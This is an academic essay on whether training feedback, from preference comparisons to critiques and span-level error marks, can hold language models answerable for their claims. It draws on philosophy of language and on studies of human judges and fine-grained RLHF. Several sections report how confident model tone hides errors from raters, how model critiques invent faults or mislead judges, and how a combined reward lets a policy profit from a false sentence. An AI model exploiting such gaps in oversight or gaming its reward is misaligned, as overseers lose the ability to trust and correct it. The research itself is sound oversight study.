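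Richer feedback can at least describe an internal sanction, meaning a change in what the model is entitled to say. A critic might write that the model may no longer rely on the weekday timetable, so its advice to leave the restaurant at half past ten has no support. A person scoring steps does something similar by marking down every later step that depends on a refuted one. A bare comparison can do neither. However, a critic can describe a change in what the model is entitled to say without bringing it about.

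### Correcting a speaker or adjusting a machine

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that human correction differs in kind from fine-tuning. Children learn a language from people who treat what they say as right or wrong, and who also hold them answerable for it, expecting them to respond to objections and change what they say. The child thereby enters a practice. Fine-tuning, including RLHF, introduces some correction, but Sambrotta thinks it only calibrates the model to reproduce regularities, so the norms the model acquires remain statistical norms about which words follow which. Sambrotta also rejects proto-assertion, because models respond to these different norms rather than partly grasping the norms of inference.

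The claim about statistics describes the first stage of training better than the second. RLHF rewards a model for outputs that a judge prefers, and the judge may care whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Sambrotta can answer that a model trained this way still only behaves regularly, and Brandom denies that behaving regularly is the same as following a rule. But an outside observer could say the same of a well-taught child. Sambrotta's own account also distinguishes correction from classification by how the corrector treats the speaker. A person who marks the 23:10 as false and takes the model to owe a defence has done more than classify a sentence, even if it was a mistake to expect a defence from a model. So the argument is more an objection to treating the model as a recipient of correction than to any particular format of feedback.

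In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them to explain what the recipient of feedback must be able to do. Someone who says "there is a tiger" relies on norms about when one ought to believe and say so. A listener can dispute whether the conditions hold, since the animal may be a large tabby cat, or dispute the norm itself by asking "Says who?" A model optimised for accuracy only conforms to norms, whereas a participant can offer them as reasons, ask other people for theirs and argue about them.

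Schlangen argues that sufficient accuracy would free a model from having to argue only if there were a single correct set of norms that developers could find in their data. A category such as "weed" is unlikely to have one. Accurate labelling could not have settled *Nix v. Hedden* in advance either. In that 1893 case, the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes counted as vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists would call them fruit.

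Feedback that only labels an answer "incorrect" trains a model to conform to whatever norm the labeller had in mind. A critique can state that norm, which gives a participant something to dispute, but in an ordinary training run nobody expects the policy to dispute it. Schlangen concedes that a system would come closer to meaningful language use if it kept its norms coherent, used them to explain itself and responded to corrections. Richer feedback could plausibly help with that, but it could not provide personhood, which he added as a requirement in 2025.

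A broader objection is that training can't hold anyone responsible, however detailed the feedback. It draws on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which contrasts two attitudes that people take to one another. In the participant attitude they engage with someone and may feel gratitude or resentment, while in the objective attitude they see the person as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". The objection assumes that holding someone responsible belongs to the first attitude and training to the second.

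Strawson's own remarks on children complicate this. He says parents can't take either attitude in a pure form, because young children are not yet fully capable of human and moral attitudes but are becoming so. Parents' treatment of them is a compromise that keeps shifting in one direction, and "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". So parents train their children and, gradually, also hold them responsible, and they begin correcting them very early. Schlangen cites a study in which about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to some form of repair, such as a parent asking what the child meant.

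A parent who once filled in the missing words when a child said "zoo!" will later expect that child, at fifteen, to explain where they have been. Standard RLHF has no such shift, because its loss function treats the last batch of answers exactly as it treated the first. Developers could imitate the shift by having judges first mark a model's errors and later ask it for reasons. But Strawson is talking about creatures on their way to full participation, so his remarks can't show that a model is one of them.

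Wilfrid Sellars, whose work influenced both Brandom and Schlangen, explains how criticism can be legitimate before the learner understands the rules. In "Language as Thought and as Communication" (1969), he distinguishes rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. The clock's owner can act on this rule, though the chimes don't follow it. Similarly, a child ought to respond to red things in good light with "this is red", and the child's trainers act on this by correcting wrong responses. At first the child only conforms to the rule, but later the child can follow such rules and train other people.

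Feedback can involve norms even if the policy doesn't understand them, because the trainer may. But the trainer's understanding tells us little about the policy, since a clockmaker can also criticise a clock's chimes in great detail without the clock understanding the criticism. For Sellars, the important difference is that the child eventually becomes a trainer too.

### To whom a claim is owed

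Löhr thinks that these debates overlook the listener. Someone who tells you that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to you in particular to be right and to have a good reason for saying so. Strangers can object to a person's dangerous driving, but normally only the people someone speaks to can hold them to their assertions. When a chatbot gives false information, the listener looks for someone who is answerable to them in this way, and Löhr argues that there may be nobody.

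The usual solution is to treat the chatbot as a proxy for a company. Löhr accepts this for purchases. If Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, orders socks instead of chocolate, Amazon owes the customer an apology. But he also imagines a future Alexa whose manual warns that it is still learning and will make mistakes, and which wrongly tells its owner that the sun is shining. Amazon sold a device that works as described, could not predict or control this sentence, and can't explain why the device produced it. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". He argues that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and he prefers the first option.

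However, a company can owe something to a particular listener without having foreseen every sentence. If a software fault makes a station display show 23:10, it is reasonable to expect the railway to answer to Ben, who relied on it. Schlangen likewise says that organisations must take responsibility for the "commitments" of the systems they deploy. But part of Löhr's gap remains. The railway can pay for Ben's taxi, but it can defend the displayed time only by checking a timetable. Similarly, a developer who can't find out why a model said 23:10 can compensate the user, or check the time and make its own claim, but it can't give the model's reason.

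If the company is the real speaker and the chatbot only its proxy, marking the model's errors during training is like correcting drafts in a press office. However exacting the staff are, they aren't holding the draft responsible. Williams and Bayne object to this account by distinguishing two kinds of proxy. Someone who merely reads out a script isn't the one asserting it, and chatbots seem to do more than that. A representative with some freedom does make assertions about what the principal believes, but needs the same mental capacities as any other speaker and is open to sanctions. The proxy account therefore either leaves out some of what chatbots do or brings back the original problem of whether they meet those requirements.

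The people who wrote the training texts don't supply the missing responsibility either. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model trained on text inherits the products of testimony but not the standing of a speaker who takes responsibility. The paper predicts that training will preserve general patterns of a practice more consistently than who the sources were or why they might be doubted. So a model might learn how people cite a timetable without keeping a link to any particular timetable. Feedback that demands a source addresses this weakness, but Schlangen warns that a source the model supplies is as unreliable as the claim it is meant to support.

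Löhr's view is also a problem for training with human judges, because the judge is rarely the person who asked the question. The model gave Ben the answer 23:10. A contractor who marks that answer three weeks later never planned to catch a train, so on Löhr's account the model (or whoever speaks through it) owed the contractor nothing. Brandom's account is less restrictive. It allows Carla to challenge Ana's claim even though she heard it only from Ben, so it would also allow a contractor to challenge the model's claim.

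Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also begins with the listener but asks about the speaker's attitude. His argument, slightly condensed, is that

1. a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to give the listener's goal proper weight in deciding what to say and to act accordingly;
2. present language models are incapable of discursive respect, so they are not cooperative speakers;
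3. making assertions requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in successful assertion, and this requires the ability to cooperate;
4. therefore present language models can't make assertions.

The second premise rests on reciprocity. In a joint activity, those who receive respect ought to return it, or they are "mooching". We don't owe language models this kind of respect, so they can't have been giving it to us. Almotahari uses the same reasoning against the suggestion that models make "quasi-assertions", which transmit knowledge as well as assertions do but without beliefs or intentions behind them. If quasi-assertions depend on cooperation, models can't make them, and if they don't, quasi-assertions are a different way of passing on knowledge.

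A reader who thinks that a model does take the user's goal into account might reverse the argument and conclude that we owe the model some respect. Almotahari also says that he uses "assertion" for a particular way of transmitting knowledge, which is partly a choice of terms. Judges' feedback can train a model to give answers that are more relevant and informative to the person asking, and more often true. If Almotahari is right, such training makes the model act more as it would if it had discursive respect, but the model still lacks that respect.

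### Who receives the judgement and who issues it

In InstructGPT's training, the contractors' judgements went to the reward model, which had made none of the claims they judged, and not to the policy. If holding a speaker to a claim involves putting the objection to that speaker, the contractors did not hold the policy to its claims.

But human institutions also use intermediaries. An examiner may write a mark scheme that assistants apply to scripts the examiner never sees, and the candidates still have to answer for their own mistakes. How much of the objection reaches the candidate or model matters more than whether it passes through an intermediary. A candidate can learn from a mark scheme that she used the weekday timetable, whereas the policy receives one number from the standard reward model.

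Direct preference optimisation removes the reward model from this chain, but the judge still may not be correcting the policy's own claims, because another model may have written both answers in a pair. Training then resembles giving a pupil someone else's corrected essay. The pupil may learn a lot from it, but the teacher hasn't held the pupil responsible for anything in it. Giving a critique to the model that wrote the answer avoids this problem, and also avoids reducing the judgement to a single number.

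Even then, it is hard to say exactly which speaker made the claim. Many copies of a chatbot run at once, and training changes the network between one version and the next. Schlangen lists confusion between a type and its instances as one difference between chatbots and people. Ana is one person, so she can't avoid Carla's question by saying that a different copy of her spoke to Ben.

The judge may also be a model. Arai and Tsugawa discuss reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which language models evaluate one another's outputs. They observe that no humans are present in this "discursive space" and treat it as a further case of the same normative practice. This is awkward for anyone who denies that models can undertake commitments. Brandom's scorekeepers both undertake and attribute commitments, so a model that can't undertake them presumably can't attribute them either, and its criticism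 holds no one responsible. If a model critic can attribute commitments, however, it would be odd to rule out in advance that the model being trained can undertake them, especially when the two are copies of the same network.

One solution is to treat the critic as an instrument whose authority comes from the people who use it. They choose its standards, check some of its verdicts and correct it when it goes wrong. Sellars's account supports this because it requires somebody to act on the rule, not merely conform to it. Two models that correct each other would still need someone who knows the standard they should meet. This solution works only if people can assess the critic's verdicts and sometimes do. If nobody reads the critiques, it is hard to identify anyone who holds the policy to a claim.

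### Answerability without blame

The word "responsible" can mean either liable to blame or answerable. Someone is liable to blame for what they did if resentment, punishment or a loss of privileges would be a fitting response. Someone can be answerable for a claim, and so owe a justification or a retraction, even when none of those responses would be fitting. For example, a chemist whose supplier mislabelled a bottle has to withdraw her result, but nobody should blame her for it.

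The arguments about interests matter mainly for blame. If nothing can be bad for a model, it is hard to see how anyone could punish it, and more detailed feedback would not change that.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, asks when praise and blame would fit an AI system. He argues that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility, since people are accountable precisely when they break a norm, and a system can conform to one without being committed to it. Drawing on the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he says that a committed agent must be prepared to criticise itself or accept criticism when it falls short, and to try to do better. He proposes "meta-reflection" as the sign of commitment, meaning a capacity to keep performing as well as one's resources allow by changing strategy when internal constraints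 change. For example, a model that could no longer keep a whole timetable in view might begin to check one entry at a time.

Researchers could test for this without having to find beliefs inside a network, which Fleig-Goldstein considers infeasible for the foreseeable future. But such a test seems better suited to measuring how robustly a system pursues an aim than to determining whether it owes anyone an explanation. A chess program that adapted well to a smaller memory might count as at least weakly committed to winning, but its opponent still couldn't ask it to justify a move.

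Fleig-Goldstein also remarks that the right response to a faulty thermostat is repair, not moral condemnation. But there are other responses between these two. People ask toddlers, students and colleagues "how do you know?" without condemning them, though they wouldn't ask a thermostat. Richer feedback could approach this kind of answerability, since a critique can object to a particular claim and a training exercise can give the model a turn to defend or retract it. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau also draws on Brandom to direct attention to commitment and "epistemic accountability", because a model may refer to things correctly and still say something false about them.

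Sambrotta would call a model's good defence a simulation, since behaviour alone can't give the model the status of a speaker. Schlangen would add that nobody can enforce the commitment. For Brandom, however, a commitment is a social status that depends on how members of a linguistic community treat one another. A critic who excludes models must therefore explain why people shouldn't treat a model's reliable defence as a defence. One possible reason is Brandom's requirement that speakers also keep score on each other, and researchers can at least check whether a model can keep track of what its own claims and other people's rule out.

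The internal kind of sanction could also apply here without any assumption about interests. Suppose Carla challenges the 23:10 and the model withdraws it. The model must then stop using that time as a premise, so it should also stop advising her to leave the restaurant at half past ten. Carla can hold it to this within the conversation. But unless the developer retrains the model or gives it memory across conversations, its concession to Carla will not affect what it tells the next traveller, which may again be 23:10.

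## Studies of what human judges notice when they compare, mark or criticise

A judge can hold a model responsible for a claim only after noticing that something is wrong with the claim. The earlier table of feedback formats assumed a competent and conscientious judge, but real judges are often crowdworkers who earn a fixed sum per item. Several research teams have measured what real judges notice and miss.

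### Overall ratings and marked errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed the same 900 texts to two separate groups of crowdworkers. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and four language models had written most of them. One group rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be to receive it. The other group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request.

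The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the first group's ratings from the second group's marks. Refusals lowered the ratings most. Factual mistakes and misstatements of the user's material also lowered them, but by much less. Raters may have noticed these mistakes and forgiven them, or missed them. The ratings don't show which, but raters could have held the model responsible only for mistakes they noticed.

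Marks can also be unreliable. To check that markers were paying attention, the researchers included some answers written for a different request. The instructions told markers to judge facts regardless of the request, so a true statement about sloe gin should count as true even if the user asked about bicycles. Yet markers reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers. The researchers suspect that people let their general impression of an answer influence each separate mark. This isn't scorekeeping in Brandom's sense, where rejecting one claim casts doubt on another only if the two are connected.

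The people who marked errors also gave each text an overall score. In almost every category, these scores followed the marked errors more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors primes people to care about them. But some of the difference would probably appear without priming, because each person's marks and score come from the same reading of the text.

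### What a confident tone hides

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as factually wrong.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
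|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could come from two or three answers. They were also judging their own experiment, so they were not neutral. But neither the small sample nor the researchers' possible bias comes close to explaining an elevenfold gap between the two groups on the authoritative answers. The crowdworkers had also been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

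Confidence had a similar effect on people who read a model's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one moral judgement by a model, with an image and the model's step-by-step explanation. The researchers had inserted an error into some of the explanations. A confident tone cut the odds of a participant reporting an error by nearly 40%, but hardly changed how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

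The kind of error mattered more than the tone. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those that invented a detail, but in only 39% of those that skipped a necessary premise. They also reported one in about 16% of the intact explanations. A missing premise is a fault of entitlement because it leaves the conclusion unsupported. If this result holds outside moral judgements, an "unsupported" label will be harder to collect reliably than a "contradicts itself" label, however clearly the form defines it.

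Tone can also help judges if it matches how accurate the statements are. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added hedges to all of an AI partner's wrong statements and none of its correct ones. People accepted the wrong statements 59% of the time without the hedges and 34% with them, and their acceptance of correct statements barely changed. When the system instead placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, people accepted the errors it had not hedged slightly more often than before, 62% of the time against 56%.

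### Rating, comparing and marking the same text

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether two simple forms of feedback, ratings and pairwise comparisons, lead to the same preferences. Thirteen crowdworkers rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same answers in pairs. Across 500 pairs, the preference implied by the ratings matched the direct comparison in only 40.6% of cases.

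In most of the mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other a preference. In 14.2% of all pairs, the ratings favoured one answer and the comparison favoured the other. These reversals made up about a third of the pairs in which both formats picked a winner. Given how often each format produced ties, two unrelated sets of verdicts would have matched about 33% of the time, so the 40.6% agreement is not much better than chance.

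The study can't quite establish that people apply different standards when they rate and when they compare, because different people did the two tasks and people disagree even when the task is the same. In the comparison task, a fourth worker agreed with the majority of three others about 63% of the time, with half credit where only one side called a tie. The workers' explanations don't settle the question either. In one case, those who compared liked an answer for its density, while those who rated it marked it down for the same quality. In another case the researchers describe, raters rewarded density and comparers preferred accuracy.

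Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, avoided this difficulty by having the same three professional translators judge each passage in three ways. The translators marked and classified errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and simply chose the better of two. The passages were news texts, translated from Chinese into English or from English into German. Marking one translation at a time gave the same result (a winner or a tie) as choosing between two for only about 55% of the pairs. Some of the disagreement is again due to ties, which translators declared more readily when they compared directly. The translators' habits may also have changed, because they marked single translations in 2023 and made the other judgements in 2024.

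A bare choice between two outputs loses detail, but comparing them can improve how people mark errors. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error and translators saw them separately, they marked the same words in both only 27% of the time. Seeing the translations side by side raised this to 68%, and for English to German it rose from 45% to 79%. Translators working from Chinese also found serious inaccuracies that they had missed earlier. If Ana and Ben make the same false claim, someone who challenges only Ana is not keeping score consistently, and comparison seems to help with this.

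Researchers can also combine the formats by asking for a separate comparison on each kind of fault. In *REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025), three annotators compared about 1,000 pairs of Russian answers on ten error types and then overall. Under all three scoring methods, one of the six models ranked first for not contradicting itself, while other models ranked first overall. The overall preferences alone would not have shown this. Annotators could also say that both answers were good or both bad, which an ordinary comparison doesn't allow, but they were not asked to identify which sentence was false.

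People who use the same absolute scale may not apply the same standard. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, reports that some annotators gave the top or bottom score on a five-point scale to 10% of items, while others gave one to 81%. They agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs. Taste is an extreme case, but anyone who uses a label such as "seriously wrong" also has to decide how bad an error must be to count as serious.

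### The reasons judges give

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of preferences between model answers, annotators wrote a short justification for each choice. Based on lists of words for each topic, about 49% of the justifications concerned correctness, about the same share concerned coherence, and 31% concerned length. The correctness list includes "complete" and "missing" as well as "false", so an annotator who wrote that an answer was missing a step would count as having mentioned correctness. Even with this broad list, about half of the justifications contained none of its words, so truth was probably not the stated reason for many of the choices.

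An annotator's stated reason may also explain less about their choice than it seems to. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read two answers and which reason they picked from a short list, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". Annotators who picked the same reason were not clearly more likely to agree on the better answer (the association was just short of significance, at p = 0.055). Reading behaviour was more informative, as annotators who agreed had reread the text more often, while those who disagreed had switched between the answers more often.

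People's overall preferences can also depend on qualities that don't affect their judgments of individual points. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants read criticisms of ableist language by a human and by an AI. They agreed with the two critics about equally when judging sentence by sentence, but 44% preferred the AI overall and 23% the human, mainly for style and structure. Developers who select critiques for training by overall preference may therefore get objections that are better presented but no more often right.

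### Whether a critique changes what judges see

One remedy for missed errors is to point them out to the judges. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested this with summaries that answered a question about a longer text. They asked judges to write down every flaw they could find, either unaided or with eight critiques from a model. When another person had planted a flaw in the summary and tried to hide it, judges found it 27% of the time unaided and 45% with the critiques.

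The critiques also made people judge the model's own summaries more harshly. People found a fault in 54% of these summaries unaided and 78% with critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. To check whether people were simply accepting whatever the model said, the people who had planted the flaws reviewed the criticisms, and judged 71% valid with assistance and 73% without. But people wrote more criticisms when they had help, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Many of the additional faults were minor, and the most common complaint was that the summary left something out, a kind of fault that Park and colleagues' participants tended to overlook.

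Two years later, another OpenAI team trained CriticGPT to criticise computer code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into a model's programs and describe each one, so that it knew what a good critique should find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

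CriticGPT also invented bugs much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some, and these teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone but more than people alone. Invented bugs matter for answerability because the model is faulted for a mistake it did not make, and a contractor who simply lowers a score gives the model no chance to defend the code.

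The team also tried the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that it seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly. The difference overstates how much the critiques changed reviewers' judgments, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, the result shows that reviewers can rate an answer flawless simply because they haven't noticed its problems.

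Neither OpenAI team found a clear benefit from model critiques when people had to choose between two answers. Saunders and colleagues saw small improvements that could have been noise, although critiques written by people did help. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which failed its tests. The model's critiques didn't significantly help them pick the correct solution, apparently because the model couldn't find such difficult bugs. Contractors also agreed with each other much more about whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than about which of two critiques was better. Critiques seem most useful when they direct a judge to something that can be checked.

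Later work gives clearer evidence that a model's arguments can mislead judges. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people changed their ratings of how plausible an answer to a common-sense question was after seeing a model's reasons for or against it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the items the assistant got wrong. Showing two opposed verdicts seemed to reduce the problem, but showing alternatives doesn't always protect judges. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right but didn't raise it significantly when the model was wrong.

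People may do better when they have to write the criticism themselves. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people solved fewer problems from a Chinese school-leaving mathematics exam than an AI did. But when they criticised the AI's answers, they reached the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the AI's first attempts. People who criticised critiques were right 56% of the time.

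### From noticing an error to holding someone to it

In these experiments, researchers can plant an error, change the tone or add a critique, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. This doesn't measure whether the judge holds the model responsible for what it claims.

The forms that judges filled in had no question about whether they held the model responsible for its claims. Hosking and colleagues' markers recorded whether an answer was factually incorrect, not whether its author was obliged to give a source. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors whether a critique caught the bug, included trivial complaints or invented problems. Park and colleagues came closer by asking participants whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements, but people can trust a thermometer in that sense without holding it responsible for its readings. The wording of critiques doesn't show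 much either. One from Saunders and colleagues' data reads "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." This comments on the text rather than its author, but editors write the same way about authors they certainly hold responsible.

A study could test for the attitude more directly by asking judges who have marked 23:10 as false whether they would correct the text, demand the model's source or send a doubtful traveller back to the model. It could also check whether they now doubt the advice about when to leave the restaurant, but not an unrelated sentence about the station café. Judges who doubted only the advice would be keeping score, whereas equal doubt about everything would reflect the general impression that Hosking and colleagues suspected.

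### What many comparisons can recover

A defender of comparisons can reply that models are trained on many judgements. A single choice may be vague, but thousands together might show that raters care about truth, and how much. Good evidence supports a version of this argument. Song and colleagues found little agreement between marks and choices on individual passages, but the two methods ranked the translation systems the same way in nine of the ten pairs tested, and the difference in the tenth was not statistically significant.

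Human comparisons have limited reliability even for ranking models. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analysed more than 10,000 comparisons of answers from six models, each judged by both crowdworkers and experts. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs but produced identical rankings of the six models. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing the ranking.

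Averaging also removes only the errors that judges don't share. Suppose one answer confidently gives the last train as 23:10, and another hesitantly gives the correct 22:50. Each rater has a 20% chance of noticing that the first is wrong, and then chooses the second. Raters who don't notice choose the confident answer 70% of the time. The false answer therefore wins with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$$

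The standard error of this estimate is about 5 percentage points after 100 comparisons and about half a point after 10,000, so adding raters makes it more certain that people prefer the false answer. In this example, the true answer wins only if more than about 29% of raters notice the error. Saunders and colleagues' detection rates, 27% without critiques and 45% with them, happen to fall on either side of that threshold, but they found no clear gain from model critiques in their own comparison experiment.

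Researchers can also estimate which qualities raters reward from many of their choices. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) does this with preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. But the analysis needs a separate score for each quality. Hosking and colleagues could estimate how much factual errors lowered the ratings only because a second group had marked the errors. Pairs of answers that differ in only one claim do not need such marks, because whoever prepared them has already picked out the claim to be judged.

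## Training experiments in which false or irrelevant passages are marked

Marks on particular errors can help researchers interpret people's overall preferences, and developers can also train a model on the marks directly. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had the same workers mark errors in answers from a model, T5-large, and compare its answers in pairs. They then trained the model separately on each kind of judgement. T5-large has fewer than a billion parameters, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the researchers described every stage between a worker's mark and the finished policy, so readers can trace how the marks were used.

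### What the workers marked

The questions were factual but ambiguous. One asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when Arthur Meighen took over from Robert Borden. The policy received each question with relevant Wikipedia passages. It first learned to imitate 1,000 human-written answers and then answered about 3,350 more questions. Fifteen workers, chosen through a qualification test, marked the mistakes in these answers. The resulting dataset is called QA-Feedback.

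Workers highlighted each faulty span of text and labelled it irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages, or unverifiable. To label a claim inconsistent, they had to cite a sentence from the passages that contradicted it. They labelled a claim unverifiable if no passage mentioned it. They also noted missing information and wrote a corrected version of the answer. In doing this, they picked out claims, judged them by a standard other than taste, distinguished false claims from unsupported ones, and gave something close to a reason.

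The researchers then merged the five labels into two types of error, "irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent" and "incorrect or unverifiable". Missing information was the third type. In one of their examples, a policy generated the claim that raising the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia cost about $2 billion, but the passage gives that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. One worker might say that the passage contradicts the claim, and another that it gives no figure for raising the ship, but both marks would get the same label. The difference matters because a speaker who learns that a claim is false should give it up, but can still look for a source if the claim only lacks support.

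Some false claims were never marked as false, because workers were told to ignore factual errors in text they had already marked as irrelevant. A false remark about the station café, for example, would be marked only as irrelevant. About 76% of the marked spans were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and 24% were incorrect or unverifiable.

Two workers marked each of 300 answers. They seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant or repetitive 83% of the time, and on whether the answer was complete 85% of the time. These figures include chance agreement, which is considerable for factual errors because most sentences had none. Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed less when they compared answers. Marking one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers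 to the same question. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes.

### From a mark to a number

As in InstructGPT, the judgements were used to train reward models, and the policy received only numerical scores. The relevance model scored each sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons), and the factuality model scored each sentence using the passages as input. Both gave +1 if they predicted "no error" and −1 if they predicted an error. The completeness model, trained on comparisons, gave the whole answer one score.

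The factuality model matched the workers' labels on 77.8% of sentences. This is a modest result, since about 68% of the sentences in its training data had no error and a model that always predicted "no error" would presumably have scored about 68%. Many of the factuality model's mistakes were on sentences that rephrased a passage instead of copying it. A policy could therefore avoid losing reward by copying, even when a claim in its own words would be equally well supported.

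The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, while a reward model trained on overall preferences predicted the workers' choice in 57.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific fault, but these figures exaggerate the difference. The completeness pairs came from an automatic rule that ranked answers higher if they covered more of the passage sentences behind the worker's correction, and a fixed rule is more consistent than people are.

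The combined reward for each token, the small piece of text that the policy produces at one step, is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $k$ is the type of error, $j$ indexes the $L_k$ segments that reward model $R_k$ scores, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each score is applied at the end of its segment. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model.

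Suppose the policy writes, "The last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10, and the station café sells soup. The train leaves from platform 4." The time is wrong, the detail about the café is irrelevant and the platform is right. If the reward models classify all three correctly and the completeness score is 0.2, the rewards before the penalty are as follows.

| Position in the answer | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward |
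|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "23:10," | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| After "soup." | −0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.8 |
| After "platform 4." | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.86 |

The total is 0.36. With the right time and the same completeness score it would be 1.36, so training favours the right time. But the factuality model scores whole sentences, so the penalty for the false time comes only after the mention of the soup.

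The policy can also offset the penalty for a false claim with other rewards, since they are added together. A false sentence made of two relevant sub-sentences earns 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = +0.1, so the policy earns more by including the sentence than by leaving it out. By contrast, if Carla shows that Ana gave the wrong train time, Ana has to take it back, even if she was right about the platform.

### How much the marks improved the answers

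The main automatic measure was the share of sentences in which the factuality model found no error. It was 0.749 for the starting model, 0.781 after training on comparisons and 0.816 after training on marks. This measure favours the policy trained on marks, because the same factuality model supplied its rewards. But workers who marked the answers to 200 test questions also found fewer factual errors in that policy's answers, so the advantage was probably real.

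Comparisons alone produced nearly half of the gain. Workers had based their choices on whatever errors they could find, which was enough to make the policy more accurate without a record of which sentence was false. But training on comparisons lowered the relevance score from 0.513 to 0.482, while training on marks left it unchanged.

When workers compared the two trained policies overall, they preferred the policy trained on marks in 30.5% of cases and the policy trained on comparisons in 24.5%. The other 45% were ties. If workers judged the same 200 questions, the marks policy won 61 times and lost 49. Chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that people preferred its answers overall. The marks helped more clearly with completeness, where the policy trained on them won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%.

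The choice of weights mattered more than the choice between marks and comparisons. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the factuality score to 0.860. Raising it to 0.4 reduced the score to 0.760, which was lower than the score from training with comparisons. The policy with the low relevance weight wrote longer answers and took more material from the passages. How strongly a developer discourages digressions can therefore affect how often a policy says something false.

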